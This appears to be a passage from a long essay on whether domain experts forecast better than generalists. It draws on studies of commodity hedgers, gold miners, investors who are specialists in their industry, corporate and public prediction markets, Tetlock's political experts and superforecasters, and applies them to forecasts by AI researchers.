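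Without a steady premium, the large speculators' $7.9 billion is harder to dismiss as payment for risk, since they moved between net buying and net selling. Aulerich and colleagues leave open how the speculators made this money. Counting each trader once per market, only 49% of the large speculators made a profit, the same share as among commercial traders. The group's profit came from a minority with large gains.

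Other studies disagree about whether speculators have better information. Schwarz (2012), in *Are Speculators Informed?*, studied how prices reacted when the CFTC published positions on Friday that it had collected on Tuesday. Stock index futures prices reacted in the minutes around the release. Investors would have no reason to react to three-day-old positions unless they thought speculators knew something. Schwarz also found that hedging pressure didn't explain returns in those markets. But according to LeCompte, in *Returns and Success Factors for Commodity Futures Speculators*, a study of 22 commodity markets between 1992 and 2007 found that large speculators made money in 15 by exploiting risk premiums rather than by forecasting. Sanders, Irwin and Merrin (2009), in *Smart Money?*, also cite an earlier test in grain markets in which copying speculators' positions after publication earned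 no significant profit.

### Who counts as a hedger

Most of this research relies on the CFTC's division of large traders into "commercial" and "non-commercial", which researchers commonly read as hedgers and speculators. The CFTC asks traders on a form whether they use futures or options to hedge business activities. According to Dewally and colleagues, a trader answers once for all markets, so an investment bank that hedges its share portfolio with stock index futures can count as commercial when it bets on oil. Traders also have reasons to want the commercial label, as Schwarz notes that it allows smaller deposits and that regulators watch commercial traders less closely.

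In *Who Trades Futures and How*, Ederington and Lee (2000) examined the 223 largest traders in heating oil futures. The traders classified as commercial included energy trading firms with few physical assets, many with addresses in places like the Cayman Islands, and exploration companies that produced no heating oil. Ederington and Lee concluded that researchers can't treat commercial traders as hedgers, although non-commercial traders do mostly seem to be speculators.

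How traders are classified can greatly change the agricultural results. Most index traders were swap dealers, banks that sell commodity exposure to investors, and the CFTC used to count them as commercial. If all the index traders had stayed in that category, the "hedgers" would have lost about $7.6 billion instead of $0.7 billion, and the study would have looked like strong support for Keynes.

Sorting traders by line of business, as Dewally and colleagues did, removes the worst of the problem, but real hedgers also speculate. A refiner hedging its future sales should sell gasoline and heating oil futures, yet about a third of refiners' positions in both were purchases. Cheng and Xiong (2014), in *Why Do Hedgers Trade So Much?*, studied hedgers' trading in wheat, corn, soybeans and cotton, using a narrower CFTC category of producers, merchants, processors and users. These firms sold futures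 equal to a share of the expected crop that ranged from 17% for corn to 57% for cotton. If they hedged a steady share of the crop, their positions would vary about as much as the harvest does. But from 2007 to 2011 their positions varied by 50% to 70% a year, while crop yields varied by about 7%.

Uncertainty about the harvest doesn't explain it either. The US Department of Agriculture's crop forecasts become more accurate as the harvest approaches, but hedgers kept trading just as heavily. Crop forecasts alone explained between 2% and 14% of the monthly changes in hedgers' positions, and adding the futures price raised this to between 24% and 49%. Hedgers sold more when the price rose and cut back when it fell.

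This is strange behavior for someone who only wants to reduce risk. A price rise caused by a bad harvest would leave less grain to protect, and one caused by strong demand would leave the same amount. Cheng and Xiong think hedgers may have been taking a view on prices, perhaps out of overconfidence in what they knew. They also suggest that higher prices might leave producers richer and better able to afford the deposits that hedging requires, though they doubt this could produce so much trading. The pattern may not extend to the oil traders. In *The Hedgers Response to Price Changes in Energy Futures Markets*, Bessec, Le Pen and Sevi found no significant link between positions and past returns in energy futures, but they did find one in other commodities.

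### Gold producers who try to time their market

A hedger's futures result thus combines a premium paid or received with the gains or losses from any bets on prices. Researchers have to isolate the bets to learn about forecasting, and gold mining is the best industry for this because detailed records of mining companies' hedges are public. Economists call it selective hedging when companies hedge more if they expect prices to fall and less if they expect them to rise.

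Suppose a miner hedges 30% of output in a quarter when gold falls by $10 an ounce, and 10% in the next quarter, when gold rises by $10. Per ounce produced, the hedges gain $3 and then lose $1. A miner who always hedged 20% would have gained $2 and lost $2, so the first miner's timing was worth $2. If gold had fallen by $10 in both quarters, each miner would have gained $4 on its hedges, and the timing would have been worth nothing.

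Brown, Crabb and Haushalter (2006), in *Are Firms Successful at Selective Hedging?*, followed 44 North American gold producers quarter by quarter from 1993 to 1998. On average, the companies hedged about 21% of the production they expected over the next three years, but that share changed by at least 10 percentage points in nearly a quarter of the observations. Companies hedged less after the price of gold fell, when they were presumably closer to financial trouble and under most theories of risk management they should have hedged more.

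Brown and colleagues also asked the managers about their hedging. Of the 13 companies that answered, nine said they sometimes changed the size of their hedges because of their outlook for gold, and seven said they sometimes or frequently took active positions based on their views.

The managers' timing earned a statistically significant profit, but it was small even before costs. Gold prices in those years tended to reverse, often falling after a rise, so a mechanical rule of hedging more after prices went up earned about as much as the managers did. Their knowledge of the gold business added no visible gain over that rule. Companies that hedged selectively didn't grow faster or earn more either.

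Adam and Fernando (2006), in *Hedging, Speculation, and Shareholder Value*, reached a similar conclusion about timing, calling the gains from selective hedging "small at best". But they also found that gold miners made consistent and sizable gains from their derivatives overall, the reverse of the refiners' result. Judging forecasting skill by total profit would make the miners look good and the refiners look bad, even though the miners' gains came mostly from the hedging itself and very little from choosing when to hedge.

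*Why Do Firms Engage in Selective Hedging?*, by Adam, Fernando and Salas, used ten years of data on gold miners and found no sign that the best-informed companies did the most selective hedging, as we would expect if the practice rested on real knowledge. Companies short of money did more of it, which suggests they were gambling partly at their creditors' expense. *Managerial Biases and Corporate Risk Management* instead treats unprofitable selective hedging as a sign that managers are not fully rational. Under either explanation, a manager's willingness to bet on the gold price was poor evidence of knowledge about it.

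### How far an AI researcher resembles a hedger

Like an oil producer, an AI researcher whose salary and shares depend on AI loses money if one market falls. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that some model will pass a difficult test by December, and expects her shares to fall if none does. As insurance, she might pay 35 cents on a prediction market for a contract that pays $1 if no model passes. By her own estimate the contract is worth 30 cents, so she expects to lose 5 cents on it. Anyone who inferred her forecast from the trade would think she put the chance of success at 65% or less.

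Hedging can explain an AI researcher's losses only if the researcher was betting against AI progress. Employees of AI companies who keep their shares and put their savings into other AI companies are adding to the risk they already have, as an oil producer would by buying oil futures. Their losses can't be explained as an insurance premium.

An oil producer can hedge by selling futures at $70 without predicting that oil will be $70, but hedging doesn't affect the forecasts of researchers who answer a survey or enter a forecasting tournament. They aren't buying insurance, and under the Brier score an engineer who believes the chance is 70% does best by saying 70%. If domain experts score badly in a tournament, hedging doesn't explain it. A stake in AI could bias what researchers believe or say in public, but that is a different problem.

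None of these studies scored a hedger's forecast. Brown and colleagues asked managers whether they acted on their outlook for gold, but didn't record the outlook itself. Refiners' losses would look the same even if they forecast oil prices better than hedge funds do. A direct test would score probabilities from both groups on the same questions.

The gold miners are a closer parallel to the worry about AI experts. Their managers were specialists who believed that knowing the industry helped them predict the gold price. They acted on that belief and did about as well as a simple rule. But they were competing with a worldwide market price, and most questions about AI capabilities have no such price. The miners' record is a reason to doubt that specialists can improve much on a good public forecast, though it gives no reason to think they would do worse than outsiders.

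Gold miners also have little influence over the gold price, which depends on buyers, currencies and other producers. They know far more about their own mines. For an engineer at an AI company, predicting what the company's next model will score on a test is like a miner predicting next quarter's output, while predicting how capable AI in general will be in five years is like a miner predicting the price of gold.

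## Employees and industry specialists who trade on what they know

Gold mine managers had to forecast a price that traders all over the world were also forecasting. Specialists might do better with something fewer people study, such as shares in smaller companies in their own line of work. Studies of such trades have had conflicting results. Ordinary employees in Norway did badly with shares in their own industry, while American fund managers and executives did well.

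Døskeland and Hvide (2011), in *Do Individual Investors Have Asymmetric Information Based on Work Experience?*, give an example of how a specialist could profit. In November 1997, *Nature* published an article on a possible breakthrough in cancer treatment. The *New York Times* didn't cover it until the following May, when shares in EntreMed, the biotech company that held the licensing rights, rose sharply and stayed high. A cancer biologist who understood the article had about six months to buy shares before most investors heard the news.

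### Employees who buy shares in their own industry

Døskeland and Hvide matched records of every individual investor's share trades on the Oslo Stock Exchange with government registers of where each person worked, so they could identify, for example, an oil worker's purchases of oil shares. Their main sample had about 94,000 investors at the end of 2000, and they measured returns from 1996 to 2005. They left out everyone who worked in finance. They also left out shares in a person's current or past employer, because tax breaks and employer contributions encourage people to hold those.

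An oil worker who buys oil shares could lose savings and a job at the same time, so oil workers without special knowledge should avoid those shares. If people followed this logic, most purchases of shares in the buyer's own industry would come from well-informed investors and would do unusually well. But people held 11% of their portfolios in their own industries, about seven percentage points more than if they had spread their money across the whole market.

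After a month, the own-industry shares that people bought were 1.28% behind shares in companies of similar size and valuation, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Over a year, the own-industry shares they sold did about four percentage points better than the ones they bought. Døskeland and Hvide found similar results for investors with at least 16 years of education and for those who lived near the companies they bought.

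Døskeland and Hvide think overconfidence is the most likely explanation. Their measure counts an oil company's receptionist as an oil specialist, along with its geologists, and they acknowledge that most of these investors probably had no special information. If share prices already reflected the geologists' knowledge, that could explain why these investors made no extra profit, but not why they did worse than the market.

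### Specialists who did profit

For *What They Did in their Previous Lives* (2014), Cici and colleagues studied fund managers who had previously worked outside finance. They looked up the careers of 1,469 people who had each run a diversified US share fund alone between 1996 and 2009, and found 130 with such experience, averaging more than five years.

They compared each manager's picks from the old industry with the manager's other picks, since someone who was good at investing in general would do well on both. Over the following year, the picks from the old industry did three to five percentage points better, after adjusting for risk, while the other picks roughly matched the market. The gap was larger when managers made larger bets and when the industry's companies were hard to value. Share prices took between three months and three years to catch up, which suggests that other investors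 were slow to see what the managers had seen. *Second-career mutual fund managers can use their previous expertise well* (Diepenbrock, 2018) reports that the final study put the advantage at about 5% a year and found that managers who had risen further in their old industry did better.

The 2014 draft of the study reported that these managers held no more of their old industry than other managers did. But the abstract of the published version, *The Investment Value of Fund Managers’ Experience outside the Financial Sector* (2018), states that they held more and profited from it. The Norwegian employees also held extra, so a large position in a familiar industry can come from either knowledge or misplaced confidence.

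In *Industry Familiarity and Trading*, Ben-David, Birru and Rossi (2016) studied executives' personal accounts. They matched the reports that US company insiders must file on trades in their own firm's shares with a discount broker's records of 78,000 customers from 1991 to 1996. This identified 105 insiders, whose other trades they could then see. A portfolio that bought the shares these executives bought in their own industry, and bet against the ones they sold, would have earned 16% a year after adjusting for risk. The same method applied to their trades in other industries gave 3%, which could be due to chance. Probably fewer than 500 of the trades were in the executives' own industries, so the 16% is a rough estimate.

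An executive who buys shares in a rival is a domain expert but not necessarily an insider. Ben-David and colleagues looked for signs of private information by checking whether executives traded in step with the rival's own managers, ahead of mergers, or ahead of earnings reports from the rival or their own firm. They found no evidence of any of these, though they couldn't rule out private information completely. They conclude that executives were better than other investors at interpreting public news about their industry. Most of the executives' gains came from obscure companies that few analysts followed.

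### Executives who buy their own company's shares

Trades in an executive's own company are the most likely to rest on inside information. Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, found that insiders' purchases earned more than 6% a year beyond what their risk would justify, but that their sales earned no significant excess return. An executive might sell shares to pay a tax bill, so a sale is weaker evidence of what the executive expects.

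An earlier version, *The Profits to Insider Trading* (1999), used the trades that US insiders reported from 1975 to 1996. It estimated the gain on purchases at about 0.4% a month and found that only a third of it came within the first month, so most of it probably didn't come from news that was about to become public. Top executives did no better than other insiders. The data exclude unreported illegal trades.

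The market may also matter. Eckbo and Smith reported in 1998 that company insiders on the Oslo exchange, where the Norwegian employees also traded, made no abnormal profit on their own firms' shares.

### Why some specialists profit and others don't

Inside information can explain the executives' gains on their own companies, but it is a poor explanation for their gains on rivals or for the gains of the fund managers, who had left their old industries before they began running funds. Both groups apparently got more out of public information than other investors did. They had also learned to value companies. 70% of the fund managers had an MBA, and the executives ran businesses. Most of the Norwegian employees had industry experience but not that training.

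Ben-David and colleagues also defined industries more narrowly than Døskeland and Hvide did, and got a smaller estimate when they tried broader categories. Some of the Norwegian purchases may have been in companies that had little to do with the investor's work.

Concentrating a portfolio helps an investor only when confidence is a good guide to accuracy. The fund managers did best on their biggest bets, so they seem to have known which of their ideas were strong. The average Norwegian investor owned only 2.2 stocks, but their extra bets on their own industries didn't pay off.

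An AI researcher who forecasts a competitor's next model is in much the same position as an executive who buys shares in a rival. The evidence suggests that expertise could help, especially on narrow questions that few others follow, but that working in the field is not enough to forecast well.

### Prediction markets inside companies

Companies have also let employees bet on the company's future. These bets test forecasting more directly than share trading does, because the questions have definite answers and the market price can be compared with the company's official forecast.

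*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous "Firm X", which a 2013 draft identifies as Koch Industries. The markets had few traders and weak incentives, and some traders had an interest in the outcome. They still improved on the experts' forecasts at all three firms, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%, which is equivalent to making the typical miss about 13% smaller. Both the traders and the official forecasters worked for the company, so this result is about the benefit of combining many people's information and doesn't show that employees forecast better than outsiders.

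The main flaw was that Google's traders were too optimistic about Google. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that newly hired employees tended to take the optimistic side, and that the optimism was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other made strongly correlated bets. If neighbors had copied each other's opinions, ten of their bets would contain much less information than ten independent ones.

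Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that these errors generally shrank over time. Experienced traders and those with good records bet against them, while less skilled traders left. A survey of a company's staff would give new hires and proven forecasters equal weight, so it would probably be more optimistic than an established market.

Cowgill helped start Google's market and so had an interest in its success. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second internal market, later found the same optimism and the same correlation between neighbors there.

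### Google's two internal markets

The first market, Prophit, opened in April 2005. According to Dan Schwarz, in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, about 20% of employees placed bets over the next three years, competing for $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Prophit had questions on more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. Its prices were well calibrated and became more so over time. When the market gave Google a very low chance of hiring a senior executive on schedule, the company's leaders made what one of them called "some hard decisions" and completed the hire on time. (That decision also made the market's forecast wrong, a problem for any forecast that the people in charge can see and act on.)

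Google had wanted to offer Prophit to the public. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the US, so Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked the CFTC to allow prediction markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, policymakers in Washington became less willing to loosen financial rules, and Prophit closed in 2011.

Schwarz launched its successor, Gleangen, in April 2020. By late 2022, about 15,000 people had placed a bet on it, but managers made little use of the results. Schwarz tried to persuade the teams that forecast Google's need for data centers to use it. Most of their managers accepted that it would improve accuracy, but they cared more about having a transparent process that was easy to adjust. Earlier, at Waymo, the self-driving car company that was once part of Google, a vice president had said that a market on safety data would help divisions share information, then said that this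 conflicted with the division's goal of restricting information.

In 2022, Gleangen ran a contest on large language models with the leaders of Google's main language-model teams. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schwarz recalls that most employees close to Google's models were much less surprised than management. Nobody appears to have scored those employees' forecasts beforehand, but this one recollection suggests that useful knowledge inside the company did not reach the people who made decisions.

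The contest didn't help much because employees forecast the wrong things, such as how many parameters Google's next model would have and whether Google would add language models to Gmail. Executives would have learned more from forecasts about OpenAI's next model or Microsoft's plans for Outlook. Google employees would have been outsiders on those questions, but with a great deal of domain knowledge. Schwarz also thinks that forecasts about competitors are easier to act on because they don't show that anyone's own project is likely to fail. In 2024 an Anthropic employee announced that the company had started an internal market aimed at decision-makers.

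### Public bets on AI companies

Employees no longer need an internal market to bet on their employer. Polymarket, which takes bets in cryptocurrency, and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, run contracts on AI products. These are typically bets on whether a company will release a model by some date or on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of the month, and most settle within weeks or months. Questions about what AI will be able to do in several years more often appear on sites that don't use real money, such as Metaculus and Manifold.

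Sport and politics attract far more betting money than science and technology, so someone with inside information about an AI model usually can't win a large sum. In December 2025, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Four of the accounts made just over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). That is about $3,300 each, probably less than a week's pay for an engineer at a leading AI company. The Information didn't establish who owned the accounts.

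Many people might have such information, including staff, contractors, outside testers and business partners. They could profit by betting against people who bet for fun or on a hunch, but the sums are too small to give most well-paid employees much reason to risk their jobs. Those who do bet may be an unusual group.

Company rules also discourage such trading. The Information reported that more companies were extending their insider-trading bans to cover prediction markets. OpenAI has since fired an employee over such trades, according to The Information's *OpenAI Fires Employee for Prediction Market Trades*. This is the clearest known case of an AI company firing someone over prediction-market bets.

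In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google security engineer with fraud and money laundering over Polymarket bets on which people Google users had searched for most in 2025. The bets weren't about AI. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026) says the engineer used an internal tool marked "Google Confidential", risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025, and made about $1.2 million. The engineer correctly bet that the singer D4vd would rank first when market prices implied a chance near zero, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). These are allegations, and the engineer did not enter a plea at the first court hearing.

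The CFTC filed a parallel civil case. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the criminal case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. Prosecutors base the charges on the engineer's duties to Google. Commodities law has long allowed an oil producer to trade futures on what it knows about its own output, because that information belongs to the producer. But an employee who bets on an unreleased model's test scores would be using the employer's information, usually breaking a promise to keep it secret.

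### What market prices can reveal about insiders

If the allegations are true, the Google engineer looked up the answer instead of forecasting it. Similarly, a company's staff may know the planned release date of a product. A market can reveal such information before an official announcement, but it reveals little about whether the same people could estimate how fast AI will improve, which nobody can look up.

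Even when insiders bet, other traders have to guess which bets are theirs. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a model is released costs 10 cents, and someone suddenly buys many of them. Assume that an insider would buy only if the release were certain, and that anyone else's purchase contains no information. If other traders think there is a 30% chance that the buyer is an insider, the contract is worth 0.3 × $1 + 0.7 × $0.10, or 37 cents. If they think the chance is 80%, it is worth 82 cents. The price therefore depends on what traders believe about the buyer as well as on what the buyer knows.

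Identifying insiders afterwards is difficult too, because some bettors win by luck. In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had bet on unlikely outcomes. It classed 556 as potential insiders and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. If each of the 12,355 accounts had made one fair bet at 10 cents, about 1,200 would have won by luck. A winning longshot bet is therefore weak evidence of inside knowledge by itself, and investigators also need to know who placed it and when.

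The exchanges have that information more often than the public does. Kalshi's enforcement staff compare suspicious bettors with employment records and social media, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. These figures cover all subjects and don't show how many bettors were insiders.

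A price that doesn't move is even weaker evidence of what insiders know. Company rules, the law and small potential profits keep most employees out of these markets, so a market can stay at 10 cents while hundreds of people at the company know that a release is a week away.

Betting on long-range questions also ties up money. A contract that will certainly pay $1 in four years is worth only about 85 cents today to someone who can earn 4% interest elsewhere, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. An engineer who is confident that AI will pass some milestone by 2030 would have to wait years for a small profit, and might prefer to keep shares in an AI company. Asking the engineer for a probability and scoring it later would be a better way to get the forecast.

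## How a better-informed forecaster can score worse

In 1984 the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for probabilities and scoring them once the outcomes were known. By 2003, 284 officials, professors, journalists and others had made about 28,000 predictions, according to *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, Tetlock's University of Pennsylvania page about the project. Tetlock's 2005 book about the results, *Expert Political Judgment*, is the source of much of the belief in skilled outsiders, although the study didn't include any.

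### Tetlock's political experts

A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength at the next election, staying about as strong, or gaining, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a detailed summary of the book, that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They barely beat a "chimp" that gave every outcome a one-third chance, lost to simple rules that predicted more of the same, and lost heavily to statistical models.

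Some knowledge clearly helped, because Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts. But in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that the benefit stopped at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, and that a PhD or professorship added almost no predictive value. On average, the experts did no better in their own field than outside it.

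They were also overconfident. Events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*).

Tetlock found a clearer difference between styles of thinking. "Foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and changed their minds more easily, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, foxes forecast better in their own field than outside it, but hedgehogs forecast worse in theirs. An average over both groups could therefore hide that expertise helps some people and hurts others.

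Collins describes how this happened. When events surprised the experts, Tetlock calculated how far they should have changed their beliefs, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes moved 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. Both groups usually estimated odds as if their own view of the world were certain to be correct. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives an event a 90% chance, and would put the chance at 30% if the theory were wrong. The expert should forecast 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%), but most of Tetlock's experts would have said 90%.

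In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. The answer options were all plausible, so the experts got no credit for ruling out absurd outcomes, such as GDP growing by a million percent next year. This is a good defense of experts against the chimp, but it doesn't explain why they lost to the rule of predicting "more of the same".

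### The claim that volunteers beat intelligence analysts

The results interested IARPA, the intelligence research agency, which ran a larger tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams forecast about 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the European Union by a given date. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and had them work together the next year.

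In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst who had access to intercepted communications and other secret data. Many people have since repeated this as proof that skilled amateurs beat experts with classified information.

The main study cited for the claim came later, from IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. They compared the Good Judgment Project with the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where analysts traded on many of the same questions. Over 139 questions between fall 2013 and early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

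Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research reviewed this evidence in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) and argue that much of the gap may come from how the two sides combined their forecasts. The project collected probabilities directly, gave more weight to people with good records, and then "extremized" the result, pushing it toward 0% or 100%. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns a combined forecast of 70% into 84%. Extremizing can improve accuracy when people hold different evidence.

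The analysts' forecasts came from prices in a market that seems to have had little trading. Only people with security clearances could take part, so there may have been too few traders to correct a wrong price. When Leech and Yagudin compared the project's own prediction market with the analysts' market, the two performed about equally well. A plain average of the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market.

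Goldstein and colleagues chose the winning formula after seeing the results, which can make a method look better than it is. They replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the winning formula.

The 34.7% also doesn't measure superforecasters alone. *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, which Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, says the winning pool mixed superforecasters with ordinary volunteers. Good Judgment has no data comparing superforecasters directly with analysts. The paper also notes that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column must have relied largely on other evidence, perhaps the previous year's results.

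It is also unclear whether the analysts were domain experts on the questions they answered. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, notes that the tournament covered a wide range of subjects while analysts tend to specialize. A specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the ruble. Tetlock's earlier study has a similar problem. Its "dilettantes", whom many readers take for well-read amateurs, were experts forecasting outside their own area.

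Leech and Yagudin are still 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the general public, and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found little evidence that skilled forecasters beat experts. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally, and in an unpublished extension, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. They give a 40% probability that expertise helps significantly in complex fields such as machine learning, in which case recruiting machine learning specialists who enjoy forecasting might be better.

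The tie between the two markets is still surprising, because analysts with access to secrets did no better than volunteers reading the news. This suggests that the secrets were of little use on these questions or that the analysts used them badly. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found that reading intelligence reports didn't make analysts more accurate on average. The study had only five readers, and Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes its conclusions about the reports. According to Mandel, the readers who forecast best on their own also drew the most accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98, so the value of the information seems to have depended heavily on who was using it.

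### Bias, information and noise

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, a better-informed trader always forecasts better, because the trader knows exactly how reliable the information is. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, drop that assumption. Their forecasters can misread what they know without realizing it, and three things determine their accuracy:

- Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high, or too low, across many questions.
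- Information is how much of the relevant evidence the forecaster uses. It runs from 0, for none, to 1, for enough to know the outcome.
- Noise is scatter in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome.

Satopää and colleagues illustrate these with two coin tosses. Forecasters estimate the probability of two heads, which is 25% for anyone who knows nothing more. The table adds the Brier score each forecaster would average over many rounds.

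| What the forecaster learns | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.13 |
| The first toss, but wrongly believes that heads comes up 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.13 |
| The first toss, plus an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.25 |

The last forecaster has real information and still scores worse than the one who knows nothing. Knowing the first toss is useful, but taking the unrelated toss seriously does more harm than the first toss does good. (The bias in the third row costs only 0.005, which rounding hides.)

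Real forecasters have many more signals than two tosses, so the model gives each question a hidden total, Z\*, of all the evidence for and against the event. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster has an imperfect reading of that total, Z. Bias, μ, is how far Z is above or below Z\* on average. Information, γ, is the covariance between the two, or how much they move together. Noise, δ, is the variance of Z that is left over. The forecaster then states the probability

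p = Φ(Z / √(1 − γ))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and −1 into 16%. This formula gives the correct probability for a forecaster with no bias or noise. All forecasters in the model use it because they are unaware of any bias or noise they have.

### Estimating the parts from tournament data

If someone says 70% and the event doesn't happen, that one forecast can't show whether the cause was bias, noise, missing information or bad luck. Over many questions, forecasts that are too high on average show bias, forecasts that rise and fall with the outcomes show information, and variation unrelated to the outcomes is noise. Satopää and colleagues estimate all three for two groups of forecasters at once, using a Bayesian method that also gives the uncertainty in each estimate.

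They applied it to the Good Judgment Project's yes/no questions that had been open for no more than 180 days, and used the forecasts people held 30 days before the answer was known. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Change happened about one time in five. These are their estimates for superforecasters and for volunteers who worked alone without training, on 140 questions:

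| | Untrained volunteers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is none) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is complete) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is none) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Actual Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The volunteers expected too much change, had about half as much information as the superforecasters and were more than three times as noisy. With these numbers, a volunteer whose reading of the evidence is 1 would state a probability of 89% when the event's chance given that reading is 31%. A superforecaster with the same reading would state 94% when the chance is 73%.

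Satopää and colleagues estimated how much bias, information and noise each contributed to the superforecasters' advantage by replacing the volunteers' values with the superforecasters' values, one at a time. The order matters because more information helps little when noise is high, so they averaged the results over all six possible orders (the Shapley value). Lower noise cut the volunteers' Brier score by 23.5%, lower bias by 15.0% and better information by 8.1%. Noise therefore accounts for about half of the advantage, bias for just under a third and information for about a sixth. The split is almost the same when the comparison group is trained volunteers who worked in teams.

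The project trained people to consider base rates (how often similar events have happened) and to avoid common biases. Surprisingly, among people working alone, the training hardly changed bias (0.46 to 0.45) but reduced noise from 0.91 to 0.70. Starting from a base rate may make forecasts steadier even when it doesn't move their average. Working in teams reduced all three kinds of error.

The estimates imply Brier scores of roughly 0.25 for the volunteers and 0.13 for the superforecasters. Both are worse than the real scores, so the model probably exaggerates everyone's errors, although it gets the gap between the groups right. Satopää and colleagues say the noise estimate might also include systematic errors that the model doesn't represent. The model also counts overconfidence as noise, because random error pushes forecasts toward 0% and 100%, so "half noise" doesn't mean that half the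 advantage came from avoiding careless guesses.

The study compares superforecasters, the best generalists, with ordinary volunteers, and doesn't include a group of domain experts. The superforecasters had more information than the volunteers, and specialists might have more still. The tournament's questions were mostly geopolitical and generally looked more than a month ahead (Kokotajlo 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*). The study therefore doesn't show how an AI researcher's errors would divide up on a question about 2030.

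### A worked example

Some simpler arithmetic shows how an expert could know more than a generalist and still lose. Suppose both have to predict the dates on which AI systems will pass many different milestones. The forecast equals what the forecaster understands about the date, plus a constant bias, plus noise. The true date equals what the forecaster understands plus a part the forecaster can't explain. If these parts are unrelated, the average squared error is

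bias² + unexplained variance + noise variance

If the dates, measured in years, have a variance of 1 around their average, a forecaster who knows only that average and always gives it will have a mean squared error of 1.

The expert's knowledge explains 60% of the variation in dates, compared with 40% for the generalist's. But the expert's forecasts are half a year too early on average, while the generalist's are off by a tenth of a year. The expert's forecasts also have four times as much noise variance.

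| | Expert | Generalist | Expert with bias and noise halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias squared | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Noise variance | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total squared error | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The expert scores worse, 0.85 to 0.66, despite understanding much more. Halving both the expert's bias and noise variance would lower the total to 0.56, enough to win without learning anything new about AI. Halving only the noise variance would leave the expert behind, at 0.75. Halving only the bias would bring the two almost level, because the bias is squared, so halving it removes three quarters of its contribution to the total.

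Averaging the forecasts of more experts doesn't remove a bias they all share. Suppose ten experts have the same knowledge and the same bias, but independent noise. Averaging their forecasts cuts the noise variance from 0.20 to 0.02, but the total is still 0.67, slightly worse than a single generalist's. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), a follow-up paper by Satopää and colleagues, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and make better use of information.

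Averaging forecasts helps with bias when people are wrong in different directions. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the foxes' average. Those hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so their extreme forecasts partly canceled out. AI researchers' views may be less varied, if people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field.

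Training can also increase both the information and the noise in a language model's forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same model to analyze forecasts from language models trained under different scoring rules. Training with the Brier score helped mainly by increasing information. Two other rules reduced bias and increased information, but they also added noise, which offset those gains.

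### How more information leads to overconfidence

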